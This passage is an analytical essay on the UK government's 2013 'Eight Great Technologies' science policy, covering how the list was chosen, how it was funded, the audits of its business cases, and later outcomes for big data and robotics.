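# David Willetts's Eight Great Technologies: how the 2013 list was chosen and funded, and how robotics and big data fared

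## What Willetts proposed in 2013 and how the eight technologies were chosen

The Eight Great Technologies are a list of fields that the British government picked out in 2012 and 2013 for extra public investment, in the belief that British science was strong in each and that British companies could make money from it. The list was largely the work of David Willetts, then Minister for Universities and Science in the coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats. Willetts had worked in the Treasury and in Margaret Thatcher's Policy Unit before he entered Parliament in 1992, and he now served in the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills (BIS), the ministry responsible for science. On 24 January 2013 he gave a lecture at Policy Exchange, a London think tank, which published his pamphlet on the subject the same day. In the order that Willetts gave them in *Eight Great Technologies*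 (2013), the eight were:

1. big data and energy-efficient computing: finding patterns in very large and mixed data sets, with software that uses less power;
2. satellites and commercial applications of space: collecting and transmitting data from orbit, and selling services based on it;
3. robotics and autonomous systems: machines that sense and act with little or no human control, including driverless vehicles and drones;
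4. life sciences, genomics and synthetic biology: reading the genetic code and engineering new genes and organisms;
5. regenerative medicine: repairing or replacing damaged cells, tissues and organs;
6. agri-science: better crops, livestock and farming methods, mostly through genetics;
7. advanced materials and nanotechnology: materials designed from the atom up to have particular properties;
8. energy and its storage: batteries, grid storage and new energy sources.

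Willetts described the eight as general purpose technologies, meaning that, like computing, they have uses across many industries. At the end of his lecture, *Eight great technologies*, he invited the audience to return on 24 January 2023 to see how the list had fared, and described six possible outcomes, of which he expected a mixture. The technologies might arrive late. Businesses might grow out of them indirectly. The industries might develop abroad, or in Britain under foreign owners. Britain might grow large new companies of its own, or become the place where the world's multinationals do their research.

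### The missing third pillar

Willetts began his case for choosing particular technologies with two things he thought Britain already did well, science and maintaining an open, flexible economy. He cited a 2011 review in which the publisher Reed Elsevier counted over four hundred niche fields of distinctive British strength, a range he thought no other medium-sized economy could match. Britain funded this research largely by peer review, in which academics judge one another's proposals. In economic policy, governments since the failed interventions of the 1970s had preferred horizontal measures, which apply to the whole economy (such as lower corporate taxes or deregulation), to vertical ones, which favour a chosen sector, place or technology.

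He called these the first two pillars of policy and wanted to keep both, but he complained that there was nothing between them. Before most laboratory results can become products, somebody has to build a prototype, show that it works at scale and find a way to make it cheaply. This work is too applied for science funders and too risky for most investors, a gap known as the "valley of death". The third pillar was to be public support for technologies at this stage.

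British examples were easy to find. Researchers at Oxford worked out the chemistry of the lithium-ion battery around 1980, but Japanese firms developed the manufacturing techniques and came to dominate world supply. Scientists at Imperial College London invented a cement that absorbs carbon dioxide as it sets. Their company, Novacem, went into liquidation in autumn 2012 because it lacked further funding, and an Australian company bought its intellectual property.

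Willetts thought such losses happened because the British state stopped paying sooner than the American state did, though people often blame timid British investors. American agencies such as the National Institutes of Health fund work much closer to market than the British research councils do (the public bodies that fund research by field), and American departments also place early orders. In his 14 November talk *Delivering the industrial strategy*, Willetts (2012) described a developer he had met in Boston who was working on an "organ on a chip". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was paying for the research and the prototype, and the developer expected it to buy the first 10,000 units. Investing after an order like that is far less risky than funding the prototype.

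Willetts also argued that the long aversion to backing technologies had shaped the British economy, leaving it strong in finance, construction, web services and the creative industries, which all innovate without much capital-intensive research. I think most readers will want more evidence for this than he gave. The causation could as easily run the other way, because a country with few research-heavy manufacturers has fewer firms that want such support or could use it.

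### The Haldane principle and capital spending

A minister who wanted to favour particular fields also had to take account of the Haldane principle, the British convention that ministers do not choose individual research projects. It is named after Richard Burdon Haldane, a Liberal politician who wrote an influential report on the machinery of government in 1918. Only a small part of the report dealt with research policy, and according to an article in Science in Parliament (2013), people remember the report for what they believe Haldane said.

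The version in force in 2013 was Willetts's own. In a written statement to Parliament, Willetts (2010) said that researchers should decide on individual proposals through peer review, and that ministers should not set priorities within a single research council's allocation. Ministers could still name broad challenges. Willetts discussed the statement again at a later meeting, where he gave "the eight strategies" as an example of what a minister may properly do, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology (2015).

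The Haldane principle, as Willetts read it, also left capital funding to ministers. He took the principle to cover the £4.6 billion a year that the government had ring-fenced for science, which was resource funding for research, staff and running costs. Capital funding, which pays for buildings and equipment, lay outside the ring fence because governments have some discretion over the timing of major capital projects, as Willetts explained in *Our Hi-Tech Future*, a speech of January 2012. A week after the 2013 lecture, in Times Higher Education's *Outside the ring-fence, beyond Haldane* (2013), he defended the government's practice of allocating some £1.5 billion of capital directly rather than through the research councils.

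The distinction is less clear in practice. Ministers who fund a robotics laboratory influence what its researchers propose to study for years afterwards, even if the ministers never read a proposal. But the distinction still affected the list, because the money ministers could most easily direct towards it was for buildings and equipment.

### From 53 candidates to eight

Willetts insisted that the list distilled expert advice and was not his personal view. He named three sources: a forecasting exercise by the Government Office for Science; a 2010 strategy on emerging technologies from the Technology Strategy Board (now Innovate UK), the public agency that funds innovation in companies; and the research councils' advice on long-term capital investment, published in November 2012.

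The long list came from the forecasting exercise, which grew out of a short study for the Treasury in 2009. Sir John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, asked his staff to broaden that study and focus it on the 2020s. They interviewed 25 eminent people from research and business and ran five workshops for another 150. The result, the Government Office for Science's *Technology and Innovation Futures* of 2010, covered 53 technologies, from 3D printing to wind energy, with notes on market size, British capability and likely obstacles where the staff could find them. The staff identified seven broad areas of promise without ranking the 53 technologies, and said these areas came from the experts' discussions rather than an exercise in setting priorities.

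In 2012 the Government Office for Science reviewed its list for Willetts, consulting 15 academics and 26 industry experts in detail. The resulting report, *Technology and Innovation Futures*, usually called the refresh, kept the 53 technologies but changed some emphases. It gave more importance to service robots, which work alongside people and adapt to their surroundings.

Willetts thought that 53 entries were too many and that some were very narrow. In his 2023 retrospective pamphlet, *The Eight Great Technologies 10 years on*, he recalled spending the summer of 2012 reducing the advice to a few priorities that would make sense to a layman. He wanted money in the Autumn Statement, the Treasury's end-of-year announcement on tax and spending, so he brought in George Osborne, the Chancellor of the Exchequer. By his own account, he drafted the speech that Osborne gave on 9 November 2012 at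 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science.

In *Speech by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rt Hon George Osborne MP*, Osborne credited Willetts with putting the list together, named the eight technologies and said he wanted to begin a debate about them. The Autumn Statement, which included £600 million for science capital, followed less than four weeks later, on 5 December. In January Willetts reported that by and large nobody had challenged the analysis, and suggested that this might reflect all the consultation beforehand. He may be right, but there was little time to object before the Autumn Statement, and many of the people best able to do so were scientists who stood to gain from the money.

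The newest evidence was also published after the list it was supposed to support. The government's press release on the refresh, *Emerging technologies to drive growth identified*, is dated 23 November, two weeks after Osborne spoke. Willetts had presumably seen the findings earlier, and anyone could read the 2010 version, so the timing is not a serious problem. But the Government Office for Science's *Technology and Innovation Futures* (2017) places the 2012 report before the label "Eight Great Technologies", the reverse of the order in which they became public.

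Some of the headings also became broader, which makes them easier to defend ten years later. Osborne had listed synthetic biology and energy storage in November. The January pamphlet changed these to "life sciences, genomics and synthetic biology" and "energy and its storage", and its energy chapter includes small nuclear reactors.

As a further check, Willetts said in January 2013 that the eight technologies fitted a well-known American scheme of four great advances, which he listed as Bio, Nano, Info and Carbo. This check was weaker than he suggested, because he had already adjusted the American scheme to match the British one. In his January 2012 speech he had given the fourth category as Cogno, for cognitive science, and had proposed replacing it with Carbo, for low-carbon energy, because the British exercise had a separate energy group.

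### The three criteria, and how strictly they applied

The pamphlet sets three conditions for a place on the list: the field had to be an important area of scientific advance, Britain had to have a distinctive capability in it, and new technologies with identifiable commercial opportunities had to be emerging from it. The Technology Strategy Board already used similar criteria when it chose what to support, looking for a research presence, companies able to develop products, and a good chance of a sizeable global market.

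The condition about British capability mattered most. Willetts was looking for comparative advantage, meaning a distinctive British strength that could earn money in a world market. He later said such a strength could come from, for example, geography (offshore wind), a cluster around one or two outstanding researchers (graphene in Manchester), a historical inheritance (Victorian collections of wheat varieties), or a favourable culture and legal system (some kinds of genetic medicine). He distinguished comparative advantage from two other respectable reasons for public support, keeping enough expertise at home to absorb other countries' advances and protecting national security.

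The criteria work best for small satellites. The technical advance was that useful instruments had become very small, so a camera on a satellite the size of a shoebox could monitor deforestation or follow small ships off the coast of Somalia. Britain's capability came from being the only country ever to develop its own launch rockets and then give them up. Its engineers had to fit their satellites into spare room on other people's rockets, and they became very good at building small, light and cheap ones. By 2013 roughly 40 per cent of the world's small satellites came from Guildford, home of the university spin-out Surrey Satellites, and Clyde Space in Glasgow was making even smaller ones.

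On the commercial opportunity, Osborne had put the British space sector at £9 billion a year, growing by more than 8 per cent annually, with an ambition of £30 billion by 2030. Those figures cover the whole sector, including satellite telecommunications, so they are weak evidence about small satellites. The technology did succeed, and in 2023 Willetts wrote that small satellites had been the great growth story in space. By then, though, other companies had taken over both Surrey Satellites and Clyde Space. When Surrey's owner, Airbus, won the order to build a large constellation for the British-based operator OneWeb, it put the factory in Florida, so meeting all three conditions did not guarantee that production would stay in Britain.

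Willetts conceded in the pamphlet that agri-science is "not strictly a general purpose technology like the others". He included it because people tend to hear "life sciences" and think only of human medicine, and because the world would need over 40 per cent more food by 2030. Neither reason is among the three criteria, but agri-science would probably have met those anyway, because British researchers had led the decoding of the wheat genome, and breeders developed in Britain the genetic stock behind 80 per cent of the breeding chickens in an £85 billion world market. It lacked breadth of use, which Willetts had described in his November 2012 talk as one of the crucial criteria. Breadth was also his answer to the charge of picking winners, since he could say he was backing technologies that many industries would share.

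Willetts wrote that energy, like agri-science, "covers a range of different technologies", and he included it because "we need to". Space had been a borderline case a year earlier. In a speech explaining that sectors and technologies are different, he gave space as an example of a business sector but counted satellites as a general purpose technology.

This suggests that the criteria guided the choice but did not determine it. The pamphlet has no table scoring the eight technologies against the criteria, and no account of which of the 53 candidates fell short or why. With four hundred research strengths to draw on, a minister looking for a distinctive British capability could find one in most fields. The choices may still have been good, but another minister with the same reports and criteria could have chosen a different eight.

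### Digital, biological, foundational

Willetts also wanted the list to form a coherent story. Big data, satellites and robotics are digital technologies, which he called "dry", a term he picked up from researchers. Synthetic biology, regenerative medicine and agri-science are biological, or "wet". The two groups are connected because the genetic code is a kind of digital data, which computers can store and analyse. He later called advanced materials and energy foundational, since the machines and sensors depend on both. Quantum technologies joined the list soon afterwards. The grouping seems to have come after the technologies were chosen, since Osborne's speech placed synthetic biology straight after big data, and robotics and satellites last.

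The 2023 pamphlet uses technology readiness levels to describe the stage of development at which public money does most good. NASA, the American space agency, devised the scale to judge how close a technology was to use on a mission. Willetts gives the range as 1 to 10, but NASA's scale has nine levels, from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has been proven in flight. The error doesn't affect his argument, which is that the low levels need funding for basic science and that companies should be willing to invest at the high levels. He thought public money had most effect, and Britain had least capacity, in the middle levels, known as the valley of death. The coalition was setting up its Catapults, centres where companies can test technologies and scale them up, to fill that gap.

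The readiness scale suits a single device better than a whole field. The 2013 pamphlet's examples of robotics range from machines that already cleaned swimming pools to insect-sized surveillance craft that Willetts thought might be twenty years from widespread use. He did not assign a readiness level to any of the eight technologies in either the lecture or the pamphlet.

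## How the £600 million was divided, approved and followed up

Willetts announced how BIS would divide the £600 million on the day of his January 2013 lecture. The table takes its headings and sums from the government's announcement, *£600 million funding boost for science and research*. Most of the detail comes from the fuller breakdown he gave Parliament the same day, recorded in Hansard (2013).

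| Field | £ million | Share | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big data and energy-efficient computing | 189 | 31.5% | data and computing facilities in several research fields |
| Synthetic biology | 88 | 14.7% | £50m for research centres and start-ups; £38m for a centre to manufacture biological medicines |
| Advanced materials | 73 | 12.2% | £45m for facilities and equipment; £28m for the National Composites Centre in Bristol |
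| Robotics and autonomous systems | 35 | 5.8% | centres of excellence in and around universities |
| Agri-science | 30 | 5.0% | research campuses |
| Energy | 30 | 5.0% | facilities to test grid-scale storage |
| Space | 25 | 4.2% | second phase of the National Space Technology Programme |
| Regenerative medicine | 20 | 3.3% | part of the life sciences strategy |
| Campuses, metrology and equipment | 110 | 18.3% | £35m for other campuses; £25m for a measurement laboratory; £50m for general equipment |
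| Total | 600 | 100% | |

Big data received almost a third of the £600 million, more than five times as much as robotics. The eight technologies together received £490 million, but that total depends on what is counted under each one. The synthetic biology figure includes a centre for making antibodies and vaccines, which Hansard lists separately. Hansard has no separate line for agri-science, whose £30 million is part of a £65 million sum for research campuses. Some of the remaining campus money went to a space cluster at Harwell, near Oxford.

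Willetts did not explain why the shares differed so much. One likely reason is that some fields were readier than others to spend capital. Big data already had a council of ministers and industrialists to plan investment, and the government had put £150 million into computing infrastructure in October 2011. As Willetts told his audience, robotics research was fragmented and had no leading company behind it. The Technology Strategy Board had not yet produced even an outline plan for the field.

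Most of the £600 million was capital, and much of it made up for an earlier cut, so the word "boost" overstates what it achieved. The 2010 Spending Review had reduced the annual capital budget for science by 41 per cent, from £873 million to £514 million. By January 2013 the government had restored £1.5 billion of an estimated cut of almost £1.7 billion over the review period, according to Times Higher Education's *'Eight great technologies' for investment revealed* (2013). Willetts said this returned spending to roughly its level over the previous decade.

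The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, gives a lower figure for the same Autumn Statement. Its 2016 report, *BIS’s capital investment in science projects*, lists £509 million for research council facilities in big data, synthetic biology and advanced materials. The missing £91 million equals the combined funding for the composites centre (£28 million), the biological medicines centre (£38 million) and the measurement laboratory (£25 million). The audit probably left these out because none of them belonged to a research council. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the third item could instead be the space programme, which also cost £25 million.

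### What the auditors found in the business cases

A department is supposed to set out a project's options, costs, demand and benefits in a business case before it commits money. Ministers announced the £189 million for big data in January 2013, before BIS approved the business case in May. This order was common at the time. From 2011 BIS told the research councils to take a "lighter touch" with business cases, because an announcement had in effect already settled the strategic argument.

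The National Audit Office examined 20 business cases that BIS had approved between October 2007 and July 2015, out of 56 major science projects. The auditors rated each case on six points drawn mainly from the Treasury's Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending. They found that:

- 14 lacked adequate sensitivity analysis, which tests how far costs and benefits would change if the assumptions proved wrong;
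- 9 had no plan for securing the expected benefits once the project was running;
- 7 did not deal adequately with running costs or who would pay them;
- 6 did not adequately analyse alternative options;
- 5 did not adequately assess demand.

The auditors charted the ratings in green and red, listing the projects in order of approval. All eight cases approved up to November 2011 were green on running costs. Of the twelve approved later, seven were red and five green, as the chair read out in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). Another committee member said the later cases were nearly all red, which overstates the decline on running costs, but he also noted that about half of them had some analysis of options. At least two of the earlier cases failed on sensitivity analysis, since 14 cases failed in total and only twelve were approved after November 2011.

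Two of the 20 cases covered technologies on the list and dated from the months after the lecture. BIS approved both in May 2013, and neither contained an estimate of running costs.

Four options were considered for the larger of the two, the £189 million for big data and energy-efficient computing: spend the money now, do nothing, delay, or use other BIS funds that might become available at other times. Spending at once was chosen because the funding was available only for a limited time. All four options concern whether and when to spend, or from which budget. The auditors thought the deadline had narrowed the range, since the department needed projects that could use the money within the current spending period. A fuller analysis would have compared different things to buy, such as a few large computing centres or many smaller collections of data.

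It is hard to blame the officials much for this. The Treasury had set the deadline, and even a hurried project may be better than none if the Treasury will otherwise take the money back. But because of the deadline, nearly a third of the £600 million was approved without a serious test of whether another use would have been better.

The smaller case was for marine robotics, underwater vehicles that explore places such as the caverns beneath floating ice shelves. The Natural Environment Research Council provided about £13 million of capital. The business case assumed that sources outside government would pay to operate the vehicles, but it included no cost figure and no evidence that this assumption had been tested.

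Running costs matter especially when a minister has mainly capital funding to give. The National Audit Office estimated that the 56 projects, which cost £3.2 billion to build, might need another £2 billion to run between 2015 and 2021. ISIS, an older particle accelerator used to study materials, was available to scientists for about 120 days a year instead of the optimal 180 because its budget did not cover enough power and technicians.

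Business cases could be thorough even when prepared quickly. The auditors also looked at eight bids to a separate fund for university research buildings, which the government had set up in 2012. The Higher Education Funding Council for England, which ran the fund, had obtained evidence for all eight that the university could meet the running costs. Those projects were generally smaller and had to attract private or charitable money, so outside investors had their own reasons to check the figures.

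### The defence of the spending

BIS had a good record of completing the projects it funded. Of 20 newer projects in operation by 2016, 16 had stayed within budget and none was more than a year late. Many of the facilities were in heavy use. The National Audit Office did not audit the projects' scientific merit, and one of its directors told the Public Accounts Committee that it was not questioning the science case.

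BIS's most senior official, Martin Donnelly, rejected the conclusion that his department had lacked a plan for choosing projects. He said the department had adjusted to a 40 per cent cut in capital and had then followed a framework that included the eight technologies. His colleague added that every project had begun as a proposal from scientists.

David Mowat, a Conservative member of the committee, raised a different issue. He accepted that BIS delivered projects well but asked whether it had chosen the right ones. When he asked the officials to name large projects that had narrowly missed out, they named none, though they said the research councils kept their own lists of priorities. Without knowing which projects were rejected, an outsider can judge whether the chosen ones look respectable but not whether they were the best use of the money, and the same is true of the original list.

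### What the government recorded

By 2015 BIS could not say how much it had spent on each technology. A member of Parliament asked which publicly funded projects since 2010 related to each of the eight, and the government replied on 16 September with a partial list. The list, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2015), gave no amounts. The department did not routinely classify its projects by technology, and said that doing so to answer this question would cost too much.

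The spending would have been awkward to classify in any case. For example, the list puts an investment in DNA synthesis under big data but research into DNA synthesis under synthetic biology. Even so, a government needs at least an approximate record of what it spent on the eight technologies to judge whether backing them worked.

A second question was about any evaluation the government had carried out or planned of the eight technologies and of a newer capital programme, the Grand Challenges. In its reply of 28 September, also on Parallel Parliament (2015), the government said that officials assessed the Grand Challenges projects through detailed business cases. For the eight technologies, it referred to the evidence in Willetts's pamphlet. Willetts had written the pamphlet to argue for choosing them, before most of the money was spent, so it could not show what the spending had achieved.

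### Later money and the change of policy in 2015

In July 2013 Willetts announced £85 million for robotics, advanced materials and grid-scale storage equipment at more than 20 universities, according to the Automotive Council's *Willetts announces £85m for three key technologies* (2013). This was presumably most of the £110 million set aside earlier for those three fields. A later package provided £186 million for the eight technologies on top of the £600 million, including £70 million for an Agri-Tech Catalyst to take farming technologies from laboratory to market, according to Kooperation International's *£186 million boost for technologies of the future*.

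Quantum technologies, the later addition to the list, use the behaviour of single particles for computing and sensing. In September 2013 BIS approved a business case for £75 million of capital for them. This business case did include running costs and sources of funding.

In December 2014 the government published a strategy for science up to 2021, announced in *Government unveils £6 billion package for UK science and innovation* (2014). The capital plan included 15 new projects, among them a £235 million institute for advanced materials. This time BIS had held a public consultation and agreed criteria in advance, but it still gave eight of the 15 projects no score for running costs, which it intended to examine later in the business cases.

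Willetts recalled in 2023 that George Osborne had ring-fenced money for the technologies for five years. That is hard to reconcile with the original £189 million for big data, which Willetts had said in 2013 would be invested over two years and which BIS hurried to spend. He may have been including the later rounds.

Willetts left the government in 2014. Sajid Javid, who became Business Secretary after the May 2015 election, tried to dismantle most of what he regarded as industrial strategy, according to Willetts. Money already promised continued for several years, but Javid was reluctant to add to it. Innovate UK, the renamed Technology Strategy Board, disbanded its expert technology teams, and many staff left. The autumn 2015 Spending Review then cut Innovate UK's budget substantially. A senior Treasury official later told Willetts that this was the worst mistake of the whole exercise.

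Willetts is a partisan source here, since Javid was undoing his work, but the auditors' figures help show which funding changed. The same Spending Review protected the resource budget for science in real terms and confirmed £5.9 billion of capital up to 2021. Research laboratories kept their funding, while the agency that helped companies turn research into products lost some. The government had kept the first of Willetts's pillars and weakened the third, which he had designed the list to build.

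The reversal lasted little more than a year. Theresa May became Prime Minister in July 2016, and her Business Secretary, Greg Clark, organised policy around national challenges such as clean growth and an ageing population. From 2017 the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund paid for research in partnership with industry. Officials designed some of its programmes, including one on robotics, to continue funding technologies on the 2013 list.

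Other technologies fitted the new scheme less well. When Willetts asked why funding for synthetic biology was ending, officials told him it was "a technology not a challenge". UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which has combined the research councils and Innovate UK since 2018, continued some of the funding. The team behind the fund had proposed giving programme directors wide powers, on the model of DARPA, but the government chose overlapping committees.

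### The auditors' return in 2026

The National Audit Office returned to the subject in *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) and found that the way large projects were chosen had improved a good deal. DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which now sponsors UKRI. Since 2022 UKRI has run an Infrastructure Fund for facilities too big for a single research council. The councils propose projects, an advisory committee assesses them against seven published criteria, and UKRI's executive committee decides. Each project develops its full business case only after that decision. By 2026 the fund had approved 30 projects at an expected cost of £2.04 billion.

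The auditors also had specialists read six recent business cases to see whether the faults of 2016 persisted. All six projects had a compelling strategic justification, but some of the documents did not explain it clearly. Optimism was a worse problem. The case for rebuilding the John Innes Centre, a plant science institute in Norwich, seriously underestimated the risks, and UKRI now expects to pay £368 million instead of £318 million for a smaller project.

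The Infrastructure Fund cannot pay operating costs, so a council can still receive a facility that it cannot afford to run. Running costs were a problem for an atmospheric research aircraft, for example. UKRI approved a £49 million upgrade to the aircraft in 2021, based on a business case that rated the project "very low risk" before anyone had done detailed feasibility studies. It had spent £46 million by the end of 2025. In February 2026 it decided to retire the aircraft, partly because keeping it in service would have forced the Natural Environment Research Council to make large cuts elsewhere.

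Budget rules also continue to distort decisions, although they now delay spending rather than hurry it as they did in 2013. Between November 2023 and July 2025, UKRI stopped projects from bringing spending forward, even though others were running late, because it feared exceeding its overall budget. As a result, the fund's projects spent £81 million less than planned over two years. Quantum computing is partly protected from these limits because in July 2025 the Treasury approved at least £287 million over ten years for the National Quantum Computing Centre, one of only two programmes in the department with a budget that extends past the current spending period.

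In 2023 Willetts complained that preparing and clearing a business case could take more than a year, and that the Treasury's method suited a stretch of motorway better than a new technology. He had negotiated a single package for all eight technologies, and he thought some of them would now need separate business cases. The government asked him to review the process, and in 2024 he recommended fewer and shorter cases. DSIT has since limited the main text to 12 pages.

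The National Audit Office partly agrees with him. It found that the economic analyses in the reviewed cases had clearly taken considerable time to produce, but that decision-makers did not rely mainly on benefit-cost ratios, because the benefits of a single research proposal are very hard to quantify. That difficulty does not excuse the business cases of 2013. An estimate of the operating costs of a fleet of underwater vehicles, or a comparison of two ways to spend £189 million, requires no forecast of scientific discoveries and would fit easily within 12 pages.

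Evaluation has improved least. UKRI has no central register of its facilities' performance or condition, and no specific guidance for operators on monitoring them. However, it has begun to plan spending by technology. In December 2025 it set targets for research linked to the government's current priority technologies. BIS could not give Parliament that kind of breakdown in 2015.

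## What was expected of robotics and big data, and what happened

The six outcomes that Willetts described in 2013 make it possible to judge each technology against his own expectations. Willetts gave each of them a name and an illustration:

1. False dawn: the analysis holds but everything takes longer than he hoped, and robots are still "trundling round the labs" instead of waiting at tables.
2. Transmutation: new businesses emerge by an indirect route, as the chip designer ARM did from a computer that Acorn made for the BBC.
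3. Gone abroad: the technologies develop roughly as he expected, but in other countries, and Britain is left with a few multimillionaires who sold their ideas to foreign multinationals.
4. It's here but it isn't ours: the companies and their expertise stay in Britain under foreign owners. He thought the gene-sequencing company Illumina a happy example and the software company Autonomy a less happy one.
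5. Big new companies: Britain grows more firms on the scale of Vodafone or Rolls-Royce.
6. Research supplier to the world: multinationals put their laboratories in Britain, and emerging economies come to work with its universities.

Willetts separately allowed that technology might develop completely differently from how he described. One technology can fit more than one outcome, since a false dawn concerns timing while several of the others concern ownership. He did not use these labels when he assessed the technologies one by one in 2023, and the classifications that follow are not his.

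### Economical software and raw computing power

Willetts thought Britain's skill in big data could make up for its shortage of powerful computers. Britain had 25 of the world's 500 most powerful computers, against 253 in the United States and 68 in China, but he wrote that crude computing power "is not the be all and end all". British mathematicians and computer scientists were good at designing algorithms for large and varied data sets, partly because they worked on experiments such as the search for the Higgs boson at CERN. Such skills could also be used in other fields. Neuroscientists, for example, were studying brain cells with a program originally meant for data on distant stars.

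The argument for energy-efficient computing started from the same skill. A computer's energy use depends on how many calculations it performs, so an algorithm that reaches the answer in fewer steps needs less power. Britain had several of the most energy-efficient supercomputers, though not the world's most powerful computer. If good software could substitute for hardware, a medium-sized country could compete with much richer ones.

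In 2023 Willetts conceded that he had probably been too optimistic that Britain's strength in algorithms would make enormous computers less necessary. The volume of data and the raw computing power to find patterns in it seemed to be what mattered. Good algorithms are still worth having, because they reduce the computing needed for any given task, but an organisation that also has an enormous computer can do more than one with good algorithms alone. None of the six outcomes covers this mistake, which belongs with his separate warning that technology might develop differently from his description.

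The change also favoured countries that could spend more. Willetts pointed out that the British government's semiconductor strategy offered £1 billion of support in 2023, compared with $52 billion in the United States and €43 billion in the European Union.

Public computing improved after 2012. ARCHER, a £42 million national supercomputer, opened in November 2013 and was 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor, according to the National Audit Office. In its first year researchers used 71 per cent of its capacity, below the ideal 80 to 85 per cent, so a shortage of computing power was not obviously holding British researchers back at that stage. The project team began making ARCHER easier for less experienced people to use. The Hartree Centre at Daresbury in Cheshire, which helps companies use high-performance computing, was also performing well against its targets. Willetts recalled that committing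 public money had helped persuade IBM to do some of its research there, a small example of Britain supplying research to the world. But both projects began before the 2012 Autumn Statement, so they are not evidence of what the £189 million for big data achieved.

### Old records and a new study

Willetts also claimed that Britain's long and stable history had left it with unusually complete data. He listed weather observations that go back in part to 1659, farming experiments that have run since 1843, a national census with a 210-year history, studies that follow people from birth (the oldest began in 1946), and NHS records tied to a unique number for each patient.

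This claim has held up better than the one about software, but the records have been hard to use. In 2023 Willetts still described British healthcare data as world-leading, but admitted that getting access to NHS data and deploying it was "proving very hard". One basic fault was that NHS data recorded when a woman was pregnant but had no entry for giving birth. Women therefore stayed pregnant in the records, and during the Covid pandemic the advice against vaccinating pregnant women could apply to them indefinitely. The government's own administrative data had proved as valuable as he expected, but using it remained "a work in progress".

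The government spent money on both robotics and big data. For big data, the National Audit Office lists £55 million for the Farr Institute of Health Informatics and related medical projects, and £42 million, against a planned £34 million, for a network that gives researchers access to administrative data. The analysis still holds, but the benefits are late, and this part of big data seems not to have fulfilled its early promise.

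UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, is an exception. Researchers across the world have used it, and Willetts attributed part of its success to continuing government support. It supports his view of British data, but it dates from 2006, so it is not evidence that the 2013 list made any difference.

The worst failure was Life Study, which Willetts described in his lecture as the most ambitious birth cohort study yet. It would follow 100,000 children from birth and link data on their genes, surroundings and school results. By the time it closed, its target was around 80,000 babies, according to a statement from Life Study and its funders. BIS had approved the project in 2011 at a planned cost of £33.5 million.

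The organisers had hoped to recruit more than 16,000 prospective mothers, but only 249 had agreed to take part by September 2015 (McKie, 2015, *Big longitudinal social study halted by lack of recruits*). The following month, the two research councils funding the study announced that they would stop. It had cost about £9 million by then, so closing it early saved most of the budget.

The funders gave recruitment as the reason. Willetts later blamed differences between medical researchers and social scientists in their conventions on matters such as the confidentiality of personal data. Both explanations may be true, since a team that disagrees about confidentiality will find it harder to tell parents what they are agreeing to, but I have seen no evidence linking the two. A more thorough business case would probably not have helped. Life Study's business case, unlike the one for big data, included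 running costs and a source of funding. The main uncertainty was whether parents would sign up, which only a trial could have settled.

Several years later, nothing had fully replaced the study. The Economic and Social Research Council's *Longitudinal Studies Strategic Review* (2022) found "a large gap in cohort measurements on young children".

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI), came after the first round of funding. BIS approved its business case in June 2014, with £20 million of capital, and it began work in 2015. According to the National Audit Office, the business case estimated the running costs but did not show that they were affordable. The Chancellor later announced a further £100 million for the institute. Soon afterwards, UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*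 stressed that the institute needed sustained core funding to deliver its strategy.

By 2025 the argument was about the Alan Turing Institute's purpose. It had applied AI to subjects such as health and the environment. Employees alleged that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had threatened to withdraw its funding unless it did more defence research. In August the institute agreed to "step up" its work on defence and national security, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Three weeks later its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she would leave. The institute was then replacing many large research projects with a smaller number of initiatives, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025).

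UKRI reviewed the institute again in 2026 and found "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but judged that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed unsatisfactory in review* (2026). Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* reported that UKRI wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and the return of external scientific scrutiny. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* set a deadline of September for a new plan, which independent assessors would then examine. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that an academic review had found the institute on the right trajectory.

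These troubles with the institute's purpose and management don't show that data science was a poor choice, but they do show how the reason for funding it has changed. Willetts chose his technologies for comparative advantage, not national security. If the institute now exists mainly for security, its commercial results are no longer a fair measure of its success.

### DeepMind

DeepMind, the best-known British AI company, does not appear in the 2013 pamphlet. Ten years later Willetts listed the world's leading AI companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Baidu and "the UK's own DeepMind, now part of Google". That description closely fits the phrase "it's here but it isn't ours". DeepMind also helps Britain supply research to the world. Willetts ranked Britain second or third as a destination for AI research, after the United States and perhaps China, and said it had almost half of Europe's 130 AI start-ups.

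Google's ownership of DeepMind matters little if the government wanted skilled work in Britain. But if it wanted another British company on the scale of Vodafone, DeepMind is not one, because Google takes the profits and makes the final decisions. Willetts did not claim that funding for the eight technologies had contributed to DeepMind's success.

### Robots for roads, seas, hospitals and reactors

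British manufacturers had been slow to install robots, and Willetts did not expect the country to lead in factory automation. Willetts looked for strengths elsewhere:

- Driverless vehicles: a group at Oxford had developed one of the first fully autonomous cars that did not depend on GPS and Google's maps.
- Marine robots: the newest British underwater vehicles could stay at sea for up to six months.
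- Medical robots: the Scottish company Touch Bionics made an artificial hand that he called the most dexterous in the world, in a market growing by about 50 per cent a year.
- Nuclear robots: OC Robotics made snake-like arms for confined and hazardous spaces. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 had shown the need for such machines, and estimates put the future market for dismantling nuclear sites at over £1 trillion.

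Willetts attributed Britain's advantage in autonomous machines largely to its skill with algorithms that process large flows of data quickly. His cases for robotics and big data therefore relied on much the same supposed strength.

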